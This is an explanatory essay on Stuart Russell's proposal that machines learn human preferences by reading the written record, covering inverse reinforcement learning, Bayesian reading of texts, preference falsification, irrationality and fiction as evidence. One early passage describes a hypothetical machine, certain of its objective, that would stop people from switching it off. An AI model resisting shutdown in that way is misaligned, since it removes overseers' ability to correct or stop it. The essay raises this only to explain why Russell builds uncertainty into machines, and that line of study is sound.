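# The written human record as evidence of human preferences

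## What is the proposal, and where does it come from?

People have left behind an enormous amount of writing, including letters, novels, law codes, ledgers, histories and web pages. Much of it concerns what somebody wanted, what they did to get it and who objected. Researchers in artificial intelligence have long struggled to tell machines what people want, and some of them have proposed that a machine could learn much of this by reading. The best-known statement of the idea comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the field's standard textbook.

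In *Human Compatible*, a book about keeping control of very capable machines, Russell (2019) argued that raw data on human preferences are abundant. Some come from direct observation through cameras, keyboards and touch screens. He wrote that the most obvious indirect evidence is the vast record of books, films and broadcasts (p. 180), and he extended the point to the oldest and dullest documents, Sumerian and Egyptian records of copper ingots traded for sacks of barley (p. 181). Such a record shows that, at that price, one party preferred the barley and the other the copper, but it doesn't show why.

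Russell pairs the written record with another indirect source, the arrangement of the world itself. An alien who looked into empty houses could guess from a vase in the middle of a table that the owners did not want it to fall. Writing has a large advantage over such physical evidence because it often contains people's opinions of what others did. A daughter's diary, for example, could show that she minded when her father missed dinner. In Quanta Magazine's 2015 interview *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer*, Russell described this kind of evidence as "who wins medals, who goes to jail, and why".

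Reading is one part of a larger design. On page 173 of the book, Russell sets out three principles for beneficial machines. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as fully as possible; it starts out uncertain what those preferences are; and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour. Most of the safety comes from the uncertainty. A machine that is sure of its objective, such as fetching coffee, has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off, because it can't achieve the objective once it is off. If it is unsure, it can treat a person's attempt to switch it off as information, since the person probably has a reason. Books count as evidence under the third principle because they describe human behaviour and because writing them is itself human behaviour.

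Before the book appeared, Russell (2017) made the case for learning from human writing in a TED talk, *3 principles for creating safer AI*. He predicted that once machines could read with understanding, they would very soon have read everything the human race has ever written. Most of that, he said, is about people doing things and other people getting upset about it, so there is a great deal to learn from. His argument rests on the quantity of writing and leaves open what the machine should do with what it finds.

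In a 2020 80,000 Hours podcast interview, *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*, Russell said that people learn about other people partly from novels, by seeing what the characters choose and sometimes why. A machine could use such material to build a general prior about human preferences. A prior is what a learner believes before it sees the evidence at hand. For example, a doctor who has never met a patient already expects that the patient dislikes pain. The machine would then refine its prior for each person it dealt with. If it learned that someone was a vegan and had voted for Donald Trump, it would have to reconcile the two facts in its model of that person.

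### Preferences and values

Russell uses "preference" in a technical sense that is much wider than taste or morality. If you watched two films, each showing in full detail a life you might lead, and could say which life you would rather have, or that you do not care, you would have a preference between them. Preferences cover everything a person might care about, from pizza toppings to the survival of humanity, arbitrarily far into the future. They also belong to particular people, and Russell wants a separate predictive model for each person on Earth. He thinks this is feasible because Facebook already maintained more than two billion profiles when he wrote.

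Russell did not always use the word "preferences". In the TED talk he spoke of human values, and had to explain at once that he meant whatever a person would prefer their life to be like, not "goody-goody values". He had dropped the term by the time of the book, because in ordinary speech values are what people use to settle moral dilemmas, and listeners kept asking him whose values he planned to install. He was still answering that question in *Human-Compatible AI*, where Gardels published his reply to an essay arguing that no conception of the good life suits all peoples and times. Russell answered that nobody he knew in the field intended to put a single universal set of values into a machine. He granted that a machine whose actions affect people with conflicting preferences must still make trade-offs between them, as any institution must.

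Russell concedes on page 174 that the technical notion is an idealisation. Nobody is born with the preferences they hold as an adult, so preferences change, and a record that spans five thousand years contains many preferences that nobody holds any more.

### Working backwards from behaviour

A reward function is a rule that assigns each situation or action a number for how desirable it is to someone. For a commuter, it might assign 10 to arriving on time with a seat, 6 to arriving on time after standing, and 0 to arriving late. Reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and searches for the behaviour that produces the most reward. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with observed behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. If the commuter lets a crowded train go when she is early but squeezes aboard when she is late, an observer can infer that she values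 a seat but values punctuality more.

Russell came to the idea in 1997, when he and two colleagues who studied animal movement wanted to train a simulated insect by reinforcement learning but did not know what reward a fly or a cockroach was maximising. He noticed on a downhill walk to the supermarket that the slope and uneven paving altered his gait, and realised that they had the problem backwards, since they already had the behaviour and needed to find the reward. The economist Tom Sargent, who later won a Nobel prize, had pioneered a similar method in the late 1970s.

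In the version most relevant here, the observer starts with a prior over possible reward functions and updates it as it observes behaviour. In Russell's example, an airline assigns Harriet a window seat and she accepts it without looking at the seat map. She probably noticed which seat it was and was probably not in a hurry, so a robot watching her should now consider it more likely that she is indifferent or prefers the window. This conclusion is provisional, and it would be weaker if she had been running for the gate.

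Imitation learning trains a system to reproduce behaviour without first working out what the behaviour was for, as when a child copies an adult's signature. Simple imitation worked poorly when Russell's colleague Pieter Abbeel built a system to learn aerobatics from expert pilots of model helicopters. Conditions were never quite the same twice, so repeating the pilots' control movements could lead to disaster. Abbeel's algorithm instead learned what path the pilots were trying to fly, and then flew it better than they did because it reacted faster and made fewer small mistakes.

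### Machines that read

Unlike a helicopter flight, a novel is not a neat series of situations and actions. In *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?*, a 2016 article in Scientific American, Russell expected that algorithms able to understand written and filmed accounts of people would be much easier to design than superintelligent machines. Language models have largely confirmed this, though he was not describing them. They also have their own terminology.

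Engineers begin with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, across a very large body of text. It learns, for example, that "anniversary" is more likely than "umbrella" to follow "She cried because he had forgotten their". To do this well, it has to learn something about what upsets people. Pretraining is close to imitation learning, where the behaviour being imitated is writing. Whether the model also infers what the people in the text wanted is a separate question. A model with no further training is called a base model. It does little except continue text, so it may follow a question with four more questions, as on an exam paper.

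Post-training turns a base model into an assistant with a particular character and rules. One method is to train it on sample conversations in which the assistant answers politely and refuses to help with a burglary. Engineers often also use a reward model, which is trained to score answers as people would. For example, raters might compare two letters of condolence and pick the warmer one. The reward model then learns to score warmer letters higher, and the assistant learns to write letters that score well.

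In conference slides, Russell (2017) argued that a reward signal is a human action that provides information about the true reward, and should not count as the reward itself. On this view, a rater's score is evidence of what the rater wants, much as a diary entry or a receipt for barley is evidence of what the people behind it wanted, and all three need interpreting.

### Three uses of the record

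A machine that has read a great deal about what people want could use that knowledge in quite different ways, which are easy to confuse.

A machine could use the written record as a prior about people. It would tentatively assume that a new owner probably wants coffee in the morning, and drop that assumption when she makes tea. Alternatively, its designers could distil the record into a fixed reward function for it to maximise, in which case it would keep serving coffee even after she made tea. The machine could also treat the record as behaviour to copy, and try to get coffee for itself.

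As early as 2015, in his answer to the annual question of the online magazine Edge, Russell proposed that machines begin with very broad priors about human values, and that they explore "our literature and history" and converse with people at length before taking any serious action. His wording was less clear in an interview with Quanta Magazine that year, where he also said people would "have to build in these value functions", which sounds much like installing an objective. By 2019 he was calling "putting in values" exactly the mistake to avoid.

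A toy game from pages 194 and 195 of Russell's book lets us quantify the difference. Harriet values a paperclip at somewhere between $0 and $1, and a staple at $1 minus that amount. A robot that doesn't know the amount watches her make two items, then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. In Russell's version, the robot starts with no idea of the amount, so its average estimate for a paperclip is 50 cents. If it had to act before seeing Harriet make anything, it should make 50 of each, worth $50 to her, rather than 90 of either item, worth $45 on average.

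To extend Russell's example, suppose the robot has read widely about stationery and expects a paperclip to be worth 30 cents to a typical person. Before it has observed Harriet, its best choice is to make 90 staples, which it expects to be worth $63, so the reading has helped. But suppose Harriet is unusual and values a paperclip at 80 cents, and she makes two paperclips to show it. A robot that has adopted 30 cents as its fixed objective still makes 90 staples, which are worth $18 to her, while one that treats 30 cents as the average of a wide range of possible values can revise its estimate and make 90 paperclips, worth $72.

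Russell's design differs from the older kind because people keep supplying evidence about their preferences while the machine is running. If the robot could never learn anything more, this difference would disappear. Russell points out in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, a later restatement of his position, that uncertainty which nothing can resolve averages out, leaving a problem with one definite objective. Reading alone, however extensive, would therefore not amount to what he proposes.

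The prior still matters a lot. In the same paper, Russell cites a proof that a robot playing this kind of game will not leave the human worse off on average, but the proof depends on assumptions about the robot's prior. One concerns the prior's support, the set of reward functions that the robot counts as possible. Revising a probability means multiplying it by something, so a preference that starts at zero stays there whatever the person does. If the prior comes from books, and the books have led the robot to rule out some preference, a person who holds that preference cannot correct the robot. That seems the best reason for Russell's insistence on breadth.

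Russell rejects outright the idea that machines should copy the people they learn from. He remarks on page 179 that criminologists do not become criminals, and adds on page 193 that a robot that watches him drink coffee should attribute the preference to him, not to itself. He considers this easy to arrange with inverse reinforcement learning. It is less obviously easy with a system whose training begins by imitating human text, and Russell later worried about language models for that reason.

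Russell also identifies problems with the written record. It includes propaganda, fiction, "the ravings of lunatics" and the pronouncements of politicians and presidents. Writers often have reasons to be dishonest, so he would have machines interpret communications as moves in a game. Even honest writers may be deluded. Answering a question after the TED talk, he added that the evidence in books is very biased because they are mostly about kings, princes and elite white men.

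## How can a preference be inferred from a piece of writing?

A reader can infer a preference from a piece of writing by treating it as a purposeful act and asking what the author must have wanted, given their beliefs and intended audience, for the act to make sense. Even a text by a liar, or by an honest author with deluded beliefs, can therefore be good evidence of what its author wants, provided the reader can work out why they wrote it.

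For example, a flatmate sticks a note on the fridge asking everyone to leave the trifle alone. She could write the same words whether she wants it for herself or believes the cream has gone off and wants to keep the others from getting ill.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes this reasoning exact. Let R be a reward function that the author might have. Then

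P(R | text) ∝ P(text | R, beliefs, situation) × P(R)

P(R) is the reader's prior. The middle term, the likelihood, is the probability that an author with reward function R and those beliefs, in that situation, would write this text. P(R | text) is the posterior, the reader's revised probability. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The reader multiplies the prior by the likelihood for every candidate reward function, then divides each product by the sum of all the products so that the results add up to 1.

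The author's beliefs matter even if they were false. The situation includes the audience, the rewards and penalties for writing one thing or another, and what else the author could have written. A reader who is unsure about any of this has to average the likelihood over the possibilities, weighting each by its probability.

### Praise for a king

Suppose a reader finds a text praising a king. Before reading it, she thinks it as likely as not that the author admires him. In a country where authors write freely, perhaps 80% of admirers would write such praise, and 10% of everyone else would write it out of politeness. The probability that the author admires the king and would write the praise is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40, and the probability that the author doesn't admire him but would write it anyway is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Given the praise, the probability that the author admires the king is therefore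 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.05), or about 0.89.

In another country, the king imprisons people who fail to praise him, so 95% of admirers and 90% of the others write praise. The products are now 0.475 and 0.45, and the posterior probability that the writer admires the king is only 0.51. The praise is therefore almost no evidence of admiration here, although the same sentence is strong evidence in the free country. If a reader can't tell which country the text comes from and thinks them equally likely, they should average the likelihoods across the two countries. This gives 0.875 for admirers and 0.5 for the others, and a posterior of 0.64.

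If a reader is wrong about the writer's situation, her error grows as she reads more evidence. If she mistakes the second country for the first and reads two separate odes by the same frightened poet, she will put the probability that he admires the king at 0.98, when it should be 0.53.

### Moves in a game

Russell advises reading communications as moves in a game rather than as statements of fact. "Game" here is a term from game theory for any situation in which each participant's best action depends on what the others do. A person dealing with a machine whose only goal is to help her has good reason to be truthful.

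Even truthful people adapt to their audience. Russell describes a surgeon who teaches while she operates. She might point out the danger of cutting too deep or explain what to do in an emergency. None of this would make sense if she were operating alone, so an algorithm that assumes she is alone will misread it.

In the paperclip game, Harriet's best choice also depends on whether the robot is watching. If she values a paperclip at 48 cents and a staple at 52 cents, she should make two staples when nobody is watching and one of each when the robot is. Making one of each costs her 4 cents at first, but it leads the robot to make 50 of each, worth $50 to her, instead of 90 staples, worth $46.80. A robot that didn't account for her signalling would wrongly conclude that she valued the two equally.

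People convey less information to each other when their interests diverge. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modelled a sender who knows something that a receiver does not. The sender chooses a message, and the receiver then chooses an action that affects them both. In equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing strategy alone, the sender divides the range of possible facts into intervals and in effect reports only which interval the truth lies in.

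Suppose villages petition an official for grain. Each village needs between 0 and 100 sacks, every amount is equally likely, and only the villagers know how many they need. The official wants to send exactly that amount, but every village wants 10 sacks more than it needs. The official can't take precise figures at face value, because every village would then overstate its need by 10 sacks.

At most two messages can be credible. Villages that need fewer than 30 sacks say "we need a little", and the rest say "we need a lot". The official sends 15 sacks to the first group and 65 to the second, the middle of each range. A village that needs exactly 30 would like 40, which is equally far from both amounts, so it has no reason to prefer either message. If villages wanted only 2 sacks more than they needed, up to five messages could be credible, but if they wanted 25 more, the official could learn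 nothing from their petitions.

Crawford and Sobel found that, under some further assumptions, communication is more informative when the two parties' preferences are more alike. A machine interpreting old letters therefore needs information about the intended readers, since it is not one of them. A villager's letter to a cousin with the same interests is probably better evidence of a bad harvest than the village's petition to an official.

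It also helps to know how much an author cared about the reader. In *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) use a model in which a speaker gives weight λ to the listener's reward and 1 − λ to her own, so λ is 1 for a pure altruist and 0 for someone purely selfish. Suppose a tailor can recommend a coat worth 8 to the customer and 2 to himself, or a coat worth 2 to the customer and 10 to himself. He will favour the second coat unless his λ is above about 0.57. The customer can use the model to discount his advice, and someone who wants to learn about the tailor can infer from a recommendation of the second coat that his λ is probably low.

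People routinely allow for a writer's incentives. *Under the Influence* (2026) cites a finding that people consider scientific research less credible once they learn that it had private funding. Wu and colleagues tested whether language models do the same. In simple scenarios that stated the speaker's incentives, models without extended reasoning agreed well with the rational model (correlations above 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement). On 300 sponsored adverts from YouTube videos, the correlations were below 0.2, although prompting the models to think about intentions and incentives raised them substantially. The exact figures are dated because much stronger models have appeared since, but the adverts are still closer to the written record than the simple scenarios are.

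### What the author could have written instead

Listeners also consider what a speaker would have said if she had meant something else. In *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games*, Frank and Goodman (2012) showed people a set of objects and asked them to bet on which one a speaker meant by a single word. In their model, they assumed that speakers prefer specific words and so are twice as likely to choose a word that fits one object as a word that fits two.

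A speaker sees a blue square, a blue circle and a green square, and refers to one of them by saying "blue". If she meant the circle, she could have said "circle", which fits only one object, so the probability of her saying "blue" was 1/3. If she meant the blue square, her alternative was "square", which fits two objects, as "blue" does, so the probability was 1/2. A listener with no other reason to favour either object should therefore put the probability of the blue square at 0.6.

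Frank and Goodman measured the prior separately, by having people bet on which shape a speaker meant when the speaker used a word they did not know. These bets correlated only weakly (0.19) with the judgments of listeners who knew the word. When the researchers combined the bets with their model of the speaker, the correlation rose to 0.99. The experiment involved coloured shapes and helpful speakers, but the same reasoning suggests that a theatre critic who praises only the costumes probably did not like the rest of the production.

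Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, extended the approach to many other kinds of behaviour, including pushing a robot away and switching it off. The robot's designers have to specify the options the person was choosing from, which are often implicit. They also need a "grounding function", which maps each option to the outcomes it stands for, since a sentence has no reward of its own. The probability that the person picks option c is then

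P(c | R) = exp(β × R(outcome of c)) / Σ exp(β × R(outcome of each option))

where the sum runs over all the options and β measures how reliably she picks the better ones. If β is 0, she chooses at random. If it is very large, she almost always picks the best. Someone tells a robot not to go into the water, for example. The robot could obey by never moving again, but a person who wanted that would have told it to stay still.

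The formula also shows why threats make praise weaker evidence of admiration. If β is 1, and praising the king is worth 1.4 points more than silence to an admirer and 2.2 points less to anyone else, the probabilities of praise are 0.8 and 0.1, as in the free country. If everyone who stays silent then loses 4 points as punishment, the probabilities rise to more than 0.99 and about 0.86, because fear of prison outweighs most people's opinion of the king.

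Jeon and colleagues warn that an observer may misjudge the options a person was implicitly choosing from. This must happen often with old texts. A clerk who signed himself "your most humble servant" may have had only two or three acceptable endings to choose from, so the phrase is poor evidence of humility. Fiction adds a further complication, because the novelist also chooses what her characters choose.

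Jeon and colleagues combine several pieces of evidence by multiplying the likelihoods of the pieces. This is correct only if the pieces are independent given the reward function. For example, the accounts of ten chroniclers who copied from the same source are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten.

### What a trade ledger shows

Even a ledger needs interpretation, though it seems to need less than an ode. A Sumerian tablet might record that a smith gave a farmer one copper ingot for ten sacks of barley. Even if both traded freely and knew what they were getting, their preferences between copper and barley depended on what each man already had. A smith with forty ingots and an empty granary might accept this trade, then refuse it after the harvest.

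The entry shows only that the goods were worth at most ten sacks to the smith and at least ten to the farmer. The smith might have settled for six, or the farmer might have paid fifteen, and the tablet would be the same. Refused offers would narrow the range, but merchants normally record only the deals they make. The price is also a poor guide to how much the trade mattered. A smith with hungry children and one who is just stocking up might both accept ten sacks.

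A tablet may record that a farmer bought a copper ingot without showing whether he was buying for a temple, paying off a debt under threat, or mistaken about the ingot's purity. Inferring preferences from choices, which economists call "revealed preference", assumes that people choose rationally. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, accept that this is often a reasonable approximation, but point out that people who fail to achieve something achievable did not necessarily want to fail. If the farmer overpaid for the copper, for example, the purchase does not show that he wanted to overpay.

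A ledger is good evidence of its keeper's preferences because he was probably not trying to impress anyone with them. Wu and colleagues draw a similar distinction between deliberate communication, such as promoting a company's stock, and information that people reveal incidentally, as in a diary. They cite an experiment in which people revised their estimates slightly more after spying on another player's real answer than after receiving that player's advice. However, a merchant who expects a tax collector to read his ledger has reason to falsify it.

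### Public and private preferences

In 1987, the economist Timur Kuran coined the term "preference falsification" for what the frightened authors in the king example are doing. Econlib's *the prevalence of preference falsification* quotes a passage in which he distinguishes a person's public preference, which she conveys to others, from her private preference, which she would express without social pressure. She falsifies her preference when she chooses a public one that differs from the private one. A doctor who hides a terrible diagnosis from a patient is lying, but not falsifying a preference, because the lie isn't about what anyone wants. Self-censorship is also different, because it leaves a gap in the record rather than misleading text.

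Kuran's cases include communist Eastern Europe, where citizens joined in vilifying dissidents they privately admired. The pressure on each person depended partly on how many others publicly took the approved side. A thousand letters supporting the regime are therefore far from independent evidence, and a reader who multiplied their likelihoods as if they were independent would become far too confident.

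People who pretend to hold a view also have to supply facts and arguments for it if they want to sound sincere, so the reasons they give can be as false as the preference. When a regime falls, the incentives reverse, and people who had been content with it claim they had always secretly wanted reform.

A machine could give more weight to the results of secret ballots and to writing done under less pressure, such as private letters and diaries. Voters can choose only between the candidates on offer, and a diarist in a police state may write expecting that the police could read the diary. But these sources would at least help the machine estimate how often people in a given place wrote what they did not believe. It needs that estimate to choose between 0.1 and 0.9 in the king example.

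### Telling preferences from mistakes

People's behaviour can fail to reflect their preferences when they make mistakes, as well as when they are afraid or flattering someone. Russell writes on page 177 that machines must take human imperfections into account when they interpret choices. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that a machine can't work out how to do this from behaviour alone.

"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" divides a person into a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all her skill, bias and bad habits. Even if an observer knows what she would do in every situation, any reward function fits her behaviour when paired with a suitable planner. This is because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce her actual behaviour.

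If a woman resolves every January to give up smoking and is smoking again by February, four explanations fit both this pattern and everything else she will ever do. She may want to stop but lack willpower, which is what most people would say. She may want exactly this pattern, including the resolutions, and carry it out without error. She may want nothing and act by reflex. Or she may hate everything she does and always choose what she hates.

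In Bayesian terms, the likelihood of her behaviour under a given reward function is an average over possible planners, weighted by each planner's probability. Those weights cannot be inferred from behaviour alone. In the king example, they were implicit in the assumption that admirers write praise more often than other people do. A reader who assumed that people generally write the opposite of what they feel would have drawn the opposite conclusion.

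When several explanations fit the evidence, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measured an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would describe it. Any explanation that fits must contain enough information to reproduce the woman's behaviour, so none can be much shorter than a description of that behaviour. The three absurd explanations add little to that description, so they are among the simplest possible. For instance, a program describing a flawless smoker needs only the behaviour, a rule that gives 1 point to whatever she does and 0 to anything else, and an instruction to pick the action with the most points.

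Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the sensible explanation is probably longer, because it must also specify which of her actions are mistakes and how bad they are. Describing human error takes a lot of detail. For example, irrelevant numbers, such as the last digits of a social security number, affect how much people will pay for things, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as irrational, and sometimes change their minds when somebody argues with them.

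The proof that simplicity fails to distinguish a reward function from its exact opposite does not depend on the conjecture. If you reverse a person's reward function and also make her planner pursue the opposite of whatever reward function it is given, her behaviour stays the same and the description is barely longer. The proof assumes a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent one in which the sensible explanation is a single character. Inventing such a language would do little to solve the problem, because the inventor would already have to know the sensible explanation.

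A better solution is to assume something about planners or rewards that behaviour cannot establish. Armstrong and Mindermann call these "normative assumptions" and argue that people must share some of them, since people often agree about who is being irrational. For example, the formula used by Jeon and colleagues assumes that people choose better options more often and that their errors are random. This rules out the smoker who always picks what she hates, but it handles systematic errors badly, because a mistake someone makes every day looks like a preference.

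*Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) instead trained a system on examples of behaviour whose true rewards were already known, so that it could learn how behaviour goes wrong without an explicit theory of error. The system worked well on simulated robotics tasks, even with very poor demonstrations. But the method requires new behaviour to be of the same kind as the training examples, and nobody has a collection of writing by dead authors labelled with their true preferences. Guessing at a theory of error is also risky, because Schwarzer and colleagues cite a proof that, in some settings, an arbitrarily small mistake in the model of behaviour can cause an almost arbitrarily large mistake in the inferred rewards.

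### Do stated reasons help?

Authors often explain what they want, but strictly speaking their explanations add nothing to the evidence from their behaviour, because writing is also behaviour. The smoker may write in her diary that she longs to stop and is ashamed of failing. Armstrong and Mindermann's observer already knows everything she would ever write, and the diary is still consistent with her flawlessly doing what she wants, if she also wants to write those sentences.

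In practice the diary helps a great deal if the reader assumes that people with no reason to mislead usually describe their own aims more or less correctly, and that regret is usually a sign of a mistake. Together with the diary, these modest assumptions make the absurd explanations very unlikely, so one page can change how the reader interprets the smoking of thousands of cigarettes.

Armstrong and Mindermann's poker example shows both the value and the limits of such explanations. Alice has a full house against Bob. He could beat her only with four tens, which is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. She calls. She may want the money and expect to win because of the cards, or she may want to seduce Bob by letting him win and expect to lose because of his confidence. Both aims explain the call, even though they are exact opposites in this hand. Someone who could inspect Alice's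 reasoning and see that she was estimating the odds from the cards would know that she wanted the money.

If Alice wrote afterwards that she had liked her odds, she would be reporting her reasoning, and she might have misremembered it or be too embarrassed to admit the truth. Armstrong and Mindermann warn against simply adopting people's assessments of their own rationality. People are unaware of some of their own biases, and something as trivial as the order of the questions can change how they assess their own values.

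A large collection of writing has an advantage over Alice's word because it contains many people's judgments of one another's mistakes, such as those in friends' letters of advice and in novels that make fun of characters who never learn. A machine could learn from these judgments that people generally blame a smoker's relapse on weakness and do not conclude that she never wanted to stop. Its designers would still have to decide that it should trust such judgments, since it could not prove them right by reading more. But that is a much smaller assumption than a complete theory of human error, which nobody knows how to write.

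## Is fiction worse evidence than factual reports?

Fiction is worse than factual reports as evidence of what happened and how often, but it can be better evidence of what people want. A parish register might record that a woman married a clergyman in 1812, but not her reasons. A novelist who invents such a marriage can describe what the woman hoped for and feared, and what her best friend thought of it.

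It can be difficult to work out whose wants a novel is evidence of. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Russell imagined watching someone take money from a cash machine, step back and do it again. You might suspect a trick to get round the withdrawal limit, until you noticed a camera and realised that the person was acting in a film. The actor's behaviour is some evidence that he wants to get the scene right, but no evidence that he wants cash. The scene is evidence of what the director thinks an audience will believe. Russell's remark that we learn about people from the choices of characters in novels should be interpreted with the same care about whose wants those choices reflect.

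### Whose preferences are in a novel?

In Jane Austen's *Pride and Prejudice* (1813), Charlotte Lucas, who is twenty-seven and has little money, accepts a proposal from Mr Collins, a pompous clergyman whom her friend Elizabeth Bennet has just refused. An observer using inverse reinforcement learning would infer that Charlotte values security more than a husband she can respect. Charlotte confirms this when she tells Elizabeth that she asks only for a comfortable home.

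But Charlotte is fictional, so her choice is evidence of how Austen thought people worked and what she expected readers to find believable, not of a real woman's preference. Reading a hundred novels with a Charlotte in them would still not amount to observing a hundred women. Roland and So (2026), in *Generative AI & Fictionality*, describe a similar distinction by the literary theorist James Phelan. In Phelan's account, readers follow characters as people pursuing their own ends, while remaining aware that somebody invented them for a purpose.

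Austen's view of how people work is still valuable because she gives the reasons behind her characters' actions, which real behaviour doesn't show. Elizabeth turns down the wealthy Mr Darcy partly because she believes another man's lies about him. When she learns the truth she regrets it, and the reader can see which part of her refusal was a preference and which was a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone can't separate the two. A novelist can write down which is which, and Riedl (2016), in *Computational Narrative Intelligence*, considers it an advantage of learning from stories that they can make explicit the thoughts an observer normally can't see. Novels are in effect a huge collection of behaviour labelled with its motives, although the people are imaginary and the labels are only as good as the author's understanding of people.

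Austen's own preferences are harder to infer from the novel. Elizabeth ends up with love and a very large income, but that ending alone would be weak evidence that Austen approved of marrying for love, because a romantic comedy needs a wedding whatever its author thinks of marriage. We know that she did approve mainly from other evidence. She told a niece in a letter that anything was preferable to marrying without affection, and she had once accepted a wealthy man's proposal and withdrawn her acceptance the next morning.

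Readers show their preferences by what they buy. The first edition of *Pride and Prejudice* sold out within a year, and each buyer chose to pay for it. A sale shows that the buyer wanted to read about Elizabeth, which is different from wanting to be her. Roland and So cite the critic Catherine Gallagher's view that novels let readers speculate about characters' fates without risk to themselves. That is why people who would hate to be shipwrecked enjoy reading about shipwrecks. Publishers, librarians and teachers also helped select the novels that survive, so the classics partly reflect what those people thought others should read.

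The plot also depends on assumptions that Austen shared with her readers. When Elizabeth's youngest sister runs away with a man who has not married her, readers have to know that the scandal could ruin the other sisters' chances of marrying well to understand why the whole family is terrified. Austen had little reason to invent this danger, because a large part of the plot would have made no sense to readers who did not recognise it. I would trust this evidence more than the ending, but it mainly reflects the assumptions of better-off people, since her first readers could afford a novel that cost eighteen shillings and servants hardly speak in the book. Knowing what society punishes is also different from preferring it, since everyone may know the rule and detest it.

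### What an author can and cannot make up

The philosopher David Lewis, in *Truth in Fiction* (1978), asked how something can be true in a story when the author never states it. Arthur Conan Doyle never wrote that Sherlock Holmes had not visited the moons of Saturn, but readers know he hadn't. Lewis considered two ways readers might fill such gaps. They might assume that the story's world is as close as the text allows to the real world, or to the world as the author's community believed it to be.

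The two rules sometimes give different answers. In one story, Holmes attributes a death to a snake that climbed a bell rope, but a zoologist later objected that this kind of snake could not climb ropes. Holmes got the case wrong under the first rule but solved it under the second, because Conan Doyle's public did not believe that such snakes were unable to climb ropes. The second rule is more useful for a machine that infers preferences from texts. If it is right, whatever an author left unsaid is a clue to what people around him took for granted, including about one another's wants. The machine would already need to know some of those beliefs to follow the story, but it could learn them gradually from many texts of the same period.

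Authors can overrule most of these assumptions by saying otherwise. If a writer states that a horse can fly, in that story it can. Moral assumptions are harder to overrule, as philosophers have noticed since David Hume. In an example by Kendall Walton, a narrator says that a woman was right to kill her baby because it was a girl. Most readers refuse to accept this as true even within the story, and conclude that the narrator is a monster or that the author is being ironic.

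In *The Puzzle of Imaginative Resistance* (2000), Tamar Gendler argued that readers refuse because they are unwilling to imagine the moral claim, since they suspect the author of inviting them to see the real world that way too. To show that they don't refuse just because the claim is impossible to make sense of, she wrote a tale in which God punishes some mathematicians by making twelve no longer the sum of two primes, and argued that readers can go along with it. Other philosophers think that readers are unable to imagine the moral claim.

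For the purpose of learning preferences, it doesn't matter much who is right. If readers resist strange morals more than strange facts, authors have less freedom to invent the values behind a story than to invent its events. A fairy tale about a wolf can therefore be quite good evidence that its audience thought children should not be eaten, even though it is very poor evidence about how wolves behave. The constraint applies to what the narrator endorses, since characters can be as wicked as the author likes. It also depends on the original audience. If an old story calmly approves of a forced marriage, a modern reader may think the author was joking, when the lack of any excuse is really a sign that the first readers saw nothing wrong with it.

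### Reports are selective too

Factual writing describes real events, but people choose which ones to write about. Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, counted phrases in about a trillion words of web text collected around 2006. "Murdered" appeared 2,843,529 times, "hugged" 610,040 times and "blinked" 390,692 times. "Won the race" appeared more than six times as often as "lost the race", although most races have one winner and many losers. The gap between how often things happen and how often people write about them is called reporting bias.

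It can be very large. The researchers compared crashes in the United States in 2006, counting any event that damaged a plane as a crash. Per mile travelled, a motorcycle was about 650 times as likely to crash as a plane, but the web text mentioned plane crashes more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes. Cyc, a long-running project to teach a computer common sense, once produced the conclusion that everyone born before 1900 was famous, because its data included only famous people from that period.

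The phrase "was late" appeared 368,922 times and "was on time" 23,997 times. A machine that estimated lateness directly from these counts would find that people are late 94% of the time. If people are really late one time in ten, then a late arrival must be about 138 times as likely to be mentioned as a punctual one. The machine could use that ratio to correct its estimate, but calculating the ratio requires outside evidence of how often people are late.

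Gordon and Van Durme attribute the bias to two habits. People leave out what their listeners already know, so they mention a blue pencil more readily than a yellow one. They also talk about what interests them or matters to them, even when it is unsurprising. A report of a forest fire in California will mention the homes destroyed and the people hurt, but probably not the chipmunks.

This second habit makes reporting bias less damaging to a search for preferences than to a search for facts. A machine that treated the events in the text as people's choices would infer that people prefer murder to hugging. If it instead treats writing about an event as the choice, as recommended in the previous section, frequent mentions of murder are evidence that people care a great deal about it. Similarly, people write about lateness because somebody minded waiting. Counting mentions doesn't show whether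 people are for or against something, so the machine still has to read the sentences.

Ordinary wants are the hardest to recover, because people rarely mention a want that is always satisfied. Gordon and Van Durme list facts that writers almost never state, including that people act for reasons, such as getting food or pleasure and avoiding suffering. Someone who judged the strength of a want by how often people express it would rate the desire for a new phone far above the desire for air.

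Such wants do show in writing when something goes wrong. "I hadn't slept in days" implies that people normally sleep every day, and "Sally crashed her car into a tree but wasn't hurt" implies that crashes often hurt people. The same kind of inference should work for wants. "He didn't even stay to be thanked" suggests that most people like to be thanked. Fiction is full of this evidence because novelists put their characters in danger of losing what other people take for granted. A few pages about a man trapped in a flooding mine are better evidence of how much people want air than many reports of normal days at work.

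Riedl makes the related point that every story interesting enough to tell is an outlier in some way. News of a bank robbery covers what made that robbery unusual and leaves out what all robberies have in common. He suggests children's books as a partial remedy, since many explain what to expect at the doctor's or on the first day of school.

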